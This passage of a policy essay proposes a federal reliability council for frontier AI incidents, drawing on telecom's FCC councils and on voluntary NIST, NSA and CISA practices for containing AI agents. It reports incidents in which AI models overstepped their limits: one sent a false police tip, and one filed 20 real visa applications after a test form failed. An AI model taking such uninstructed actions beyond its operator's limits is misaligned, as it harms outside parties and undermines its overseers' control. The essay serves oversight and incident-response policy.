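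The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends voluntary channels for near misses and warns that broad legal triggers for compulsory reporting could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. ATIS makes much the same argument about telecom, although compulsory outage reports evidently didn't stop carriers from sharing information.

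Government testers provide some outside evidence. The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) belongs to NIST, the standards agency whose framework carriers used in 2015. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* describes partnerships in which developers let CAISSI, under its earlier name, evaluate models before release. It says US companies also work with Britain's AI Security Institute. Such tests can show what a model can do, but not whether its developer keeps good logs or would notice if the model escaped, so a council would have different work.

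The US government has already begun that work. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets them out. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and many are concrete:

- give an agent only the access it needs, and let it reach only approved network addresses;
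- keep time-stamped logs that nobody can alter unnoticed;
- before restarting, check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

The agencies also defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Members of a NIST consortium gave feedback on the practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans a standing group to exchange lessons and shape later guidance. Most parts of a council are therefore in place or planned, but there is no way to learn who follows the advice.

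### How frontier AI compares with telecom

| Condition | Telephone service | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures visible to outsiders | Outages, yes; spying through SS7, no | Sometimes, often after weeks or months |
| Agreed measure of failure | From 1992, length of outage and customers affected | A new federal definition of a control incident, but no agreed measure of its severity |
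| Compulsory incident reports | Yes, for large outages | In some states and the EU, with gaps |
| Stable engineering knowledge | Largely; advice on backup routes lasts for decades | Fairly stable for containing agents, much less so for testing what they can do |
| Number of companies | Hundreds of carriers | A handful at the frontier |
| Regulator able to escalate | The FCC, for voice service | No federal agency with clear power to write rules for developers |
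| Who bears the harm | Mostly customers, with some cost to the carrier | Often outsiders who have no dealings with the developer |

A reliability council would depend most on failures being visible, because nobody can learn from a failure that goes unnoticed. In telecom, SS7 outages fell, but outsiders still can't tell whether spying through SS7 has also fallen.

Many AI incidents resemble the spying more than the outages. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company took 72 days to notice. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* gives these figures and counts roughly 30 unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party, and outsiders would have had little chance of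 finding out about the rest if the developer had kept quiet. The writer puts the total at over 80, but he co-founded a security company and doesn't explain his count in detail.

Existing laws don't solve the problem. California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons with each other.

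Simply copying the telecom council would also leave out the FCC's power to add binding rules to voluntary practices. The FCC could add a 911 certification because it already regulated the companies. NIST can revise its ten practices as often as it likes, but no NIST rule requires developers to follow them. According to National Law Review, courts are likely to use the practices as a benchmark for reasonable care, which would give the practices some force. But a court usually hears a case only after someone has suffered harm and traced it to the developer.

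Rapid changes in what is known about AI would hinder a council less if it started with containment. Restricting an agent's network access is ordinary computer security, and advice on it should stay useful for several generations of models. But new models can make tests of biological risk obsolete, as Anthropic found, so a council that tried to settle how to measure that risk could easily publish a practice that was already out of date.

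### The case for a council

Engineers can avoid another company's mistake if someone describes it to them in enough detail, but nobody did that for Bell Atlantic in 1991. One of the causes of Anthropic's incidents would have been easy to describe to other developers. A misunderstanding with an outside evaluator left the test machines connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Another developer would need to hear about that fault first, but could then check its own test machines for it in an afternoon.

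Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* credits this kind of exchange for much of aviation's safety and criticizes AI companies for working on safety individually. That criticism is slightly overstated, since six companies share information confidentially under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement. But the airlines, hospitals and public agencies that a stray agent might reach aren't members of the forum.

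A council can also start before Congress acts. The FCC set up its first council within months of the 1991 failures, without a new statute, whereas mandatory electricity standards came 40 years after the first major blackout. The ten federal practices on AI incidents appeared about three months after the Hugging Face attack. If Congress later wants a law, it will have definitions to build on and some experience of which precautions companies find workable.

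### The case against

The most serious objection is that some harms are too severe for learning afterwards to be enough. Engineers can restore a telephone network after an outage and study the fault. All four FCC rules that replaced voluntary measures followed a public failure. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, identifying the practice that would have prevented it would not undo the harm. Near misses help only where the danger leaves warning signs that someone recognises in time. For the worst misuse, governments would need tests before release and some power to block a release, and a council shouldn't be a reason to delay either.

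Speed is another problem. The first telecom council took about eighteen months to publish its findings, and the FCC renews its councils' charters every two years. AI developers may release several models in that time. Macey and colleagues found that electricity's industry-led body had been slow to adapt to new technology, even though power stations change more slowly than AI models. A standing group with authority to revise one practice at a time would be faster, but its members would still have to agree on each change.

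AI companies on such a council would also be helping to set the tests for their own models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), criticising a federal framework that OpenAI proposed, notes that experts have no agreed way to evaluate loss of control, or even some cyber and biological capabilities. OpenAI proposed that CAISSI develop the methods later, together with the companies whose models it would evaluate. The Frontier Model Forum likewise wants companies to help define the incidents they must report. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, objects that developers already largely decide how to test their models, what result is good enough and what to disclose.

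Companies know things about their systems that a government drafter wouldn't, so excluding them would produce worse practices. But the SS7 working group had the same kind of expertise and mostly asked carriers to keep doing what they were already doing. On balance, a council seems worth having for control incidents, provided that someone other than the developers decides whether the developers have followed its advice.

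### A minimum design

A workable council needs at least five parts, and Congress would have to act before some of them could bind anyone.

| Part | Telecom result behind it | Does it need legislation? |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered, checkable practices | The FCC could build its 911 rule on practices that engineers already knew, but had to fill in vague details | No |
| Incident reports that name the relevant practice | Voluntary outage reporting drew few companies and incomplete forms | Yes, to make reports compulsory and protect candid ones |
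| Published adoption by company | After three decades, nobody knows what share of carriers follow the practices | No if companies agree; yes to compel them |
| Certification with alternatives | The flexible 911 rule took effect, while the rigid backup power rule didn't | No to begin; yes to require it |
| A stated trigger for rulemaking | The 2014 offer of flexibility in return for results lost its force when the FCC's chairman changed | Yes |

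NIST could set up the council as a federal advisory committee and ask it to make the ten existing practices more specific. Each practice should state who must do what, and how often. "Monitor agents" is as vague as the telecom practice on "periodic" audits. An inspector could, however, check whether a company tests its shutdown mechanism before every long run. The council should include academics and organisations that agents have already reached, such as the US State Department, because developers don't bear all the consequences of a weak practice.

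A developer would have to report serious control incidents and near misses, including those in training and internal use, as GovAI recommends. It would also have to identify which practice would have prevented the event and say whether it was following that practice. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a suitable case. When a practice version of a government form failed to load, one of Anthropic's models found the real State Department site and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there. A strict list of approved network addresses would probably have prevented this. If several companies reported the same gap, the council would know which practice to strengthen.

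Hoefer also points out that a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. National Law Review already advises companies to run some investigations under their lawyers' direction to keep legal protections. The best compromise is to protect the report from use in lawsuits, while letting victims sue and use other evidence. A company that hid an incident should get no protection. For the worst incidents, an independent investigator should be able to demand the logs.

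White House officials said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and they put an official in charge of designing a process. Whoever receives the reports should publish regular summaries. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades official reporting systems partly on whether authorities have published records of specific incidents they handled.

With six companies and ten practices, the council could publish a table of 60 entries showing whether each company had adopted each practice. Each entry would be "adopted", "alternative" or "neither", with a note on whether an outsider had checked it. The table would give attackers little help because it needn't describe how any control works. It would show each frontier developer's position, whereas a survey average across hundreds of carriers could obscure the position of a large one.

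A senior officer would certify the company's entries each year. A developer with an unusual system could use another method if it explained why the protection was similar. Government testers would test a sample of the claims. The companies' auditors could do more of the checking, but not if each company could pick the most lenient auditor.

As a trigger, the law would require a named agency to propose a rule if, a year after a practice appeared, any large developer had neither adopted it nor shown a good alternative. Companies with a valid certification would be exempt. The exemption would discourage free-riding, which remains a problem even among six companies. In the earlier invented example, adopting a practice cost a carrier $600,000 a year and a mandate cost it $1.1 million. If each of six companies thought its own adoption cut the chance of a mandate by a sixth, adopting would save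 it only about $183,000, so it would refuse. If refusing were certain to bring that company under the mandate, and adopting would exempt it, adopting would be cheaper whatever the other five did.

The agency should also be able to rewrite a weak draft itself. *The Key to Electric Grid Reliability* (2025) urges Congress to give the federal electricity regulator this power.

The Institute for Security and Technology warns that if Congress creates the council and cancels state AI laws in the same bill, the state laws could be gone before the federal system can function. State reporting duties should therefore stay in force at least until the federal agency is receiving mandatory reports and has staff to investigate them.
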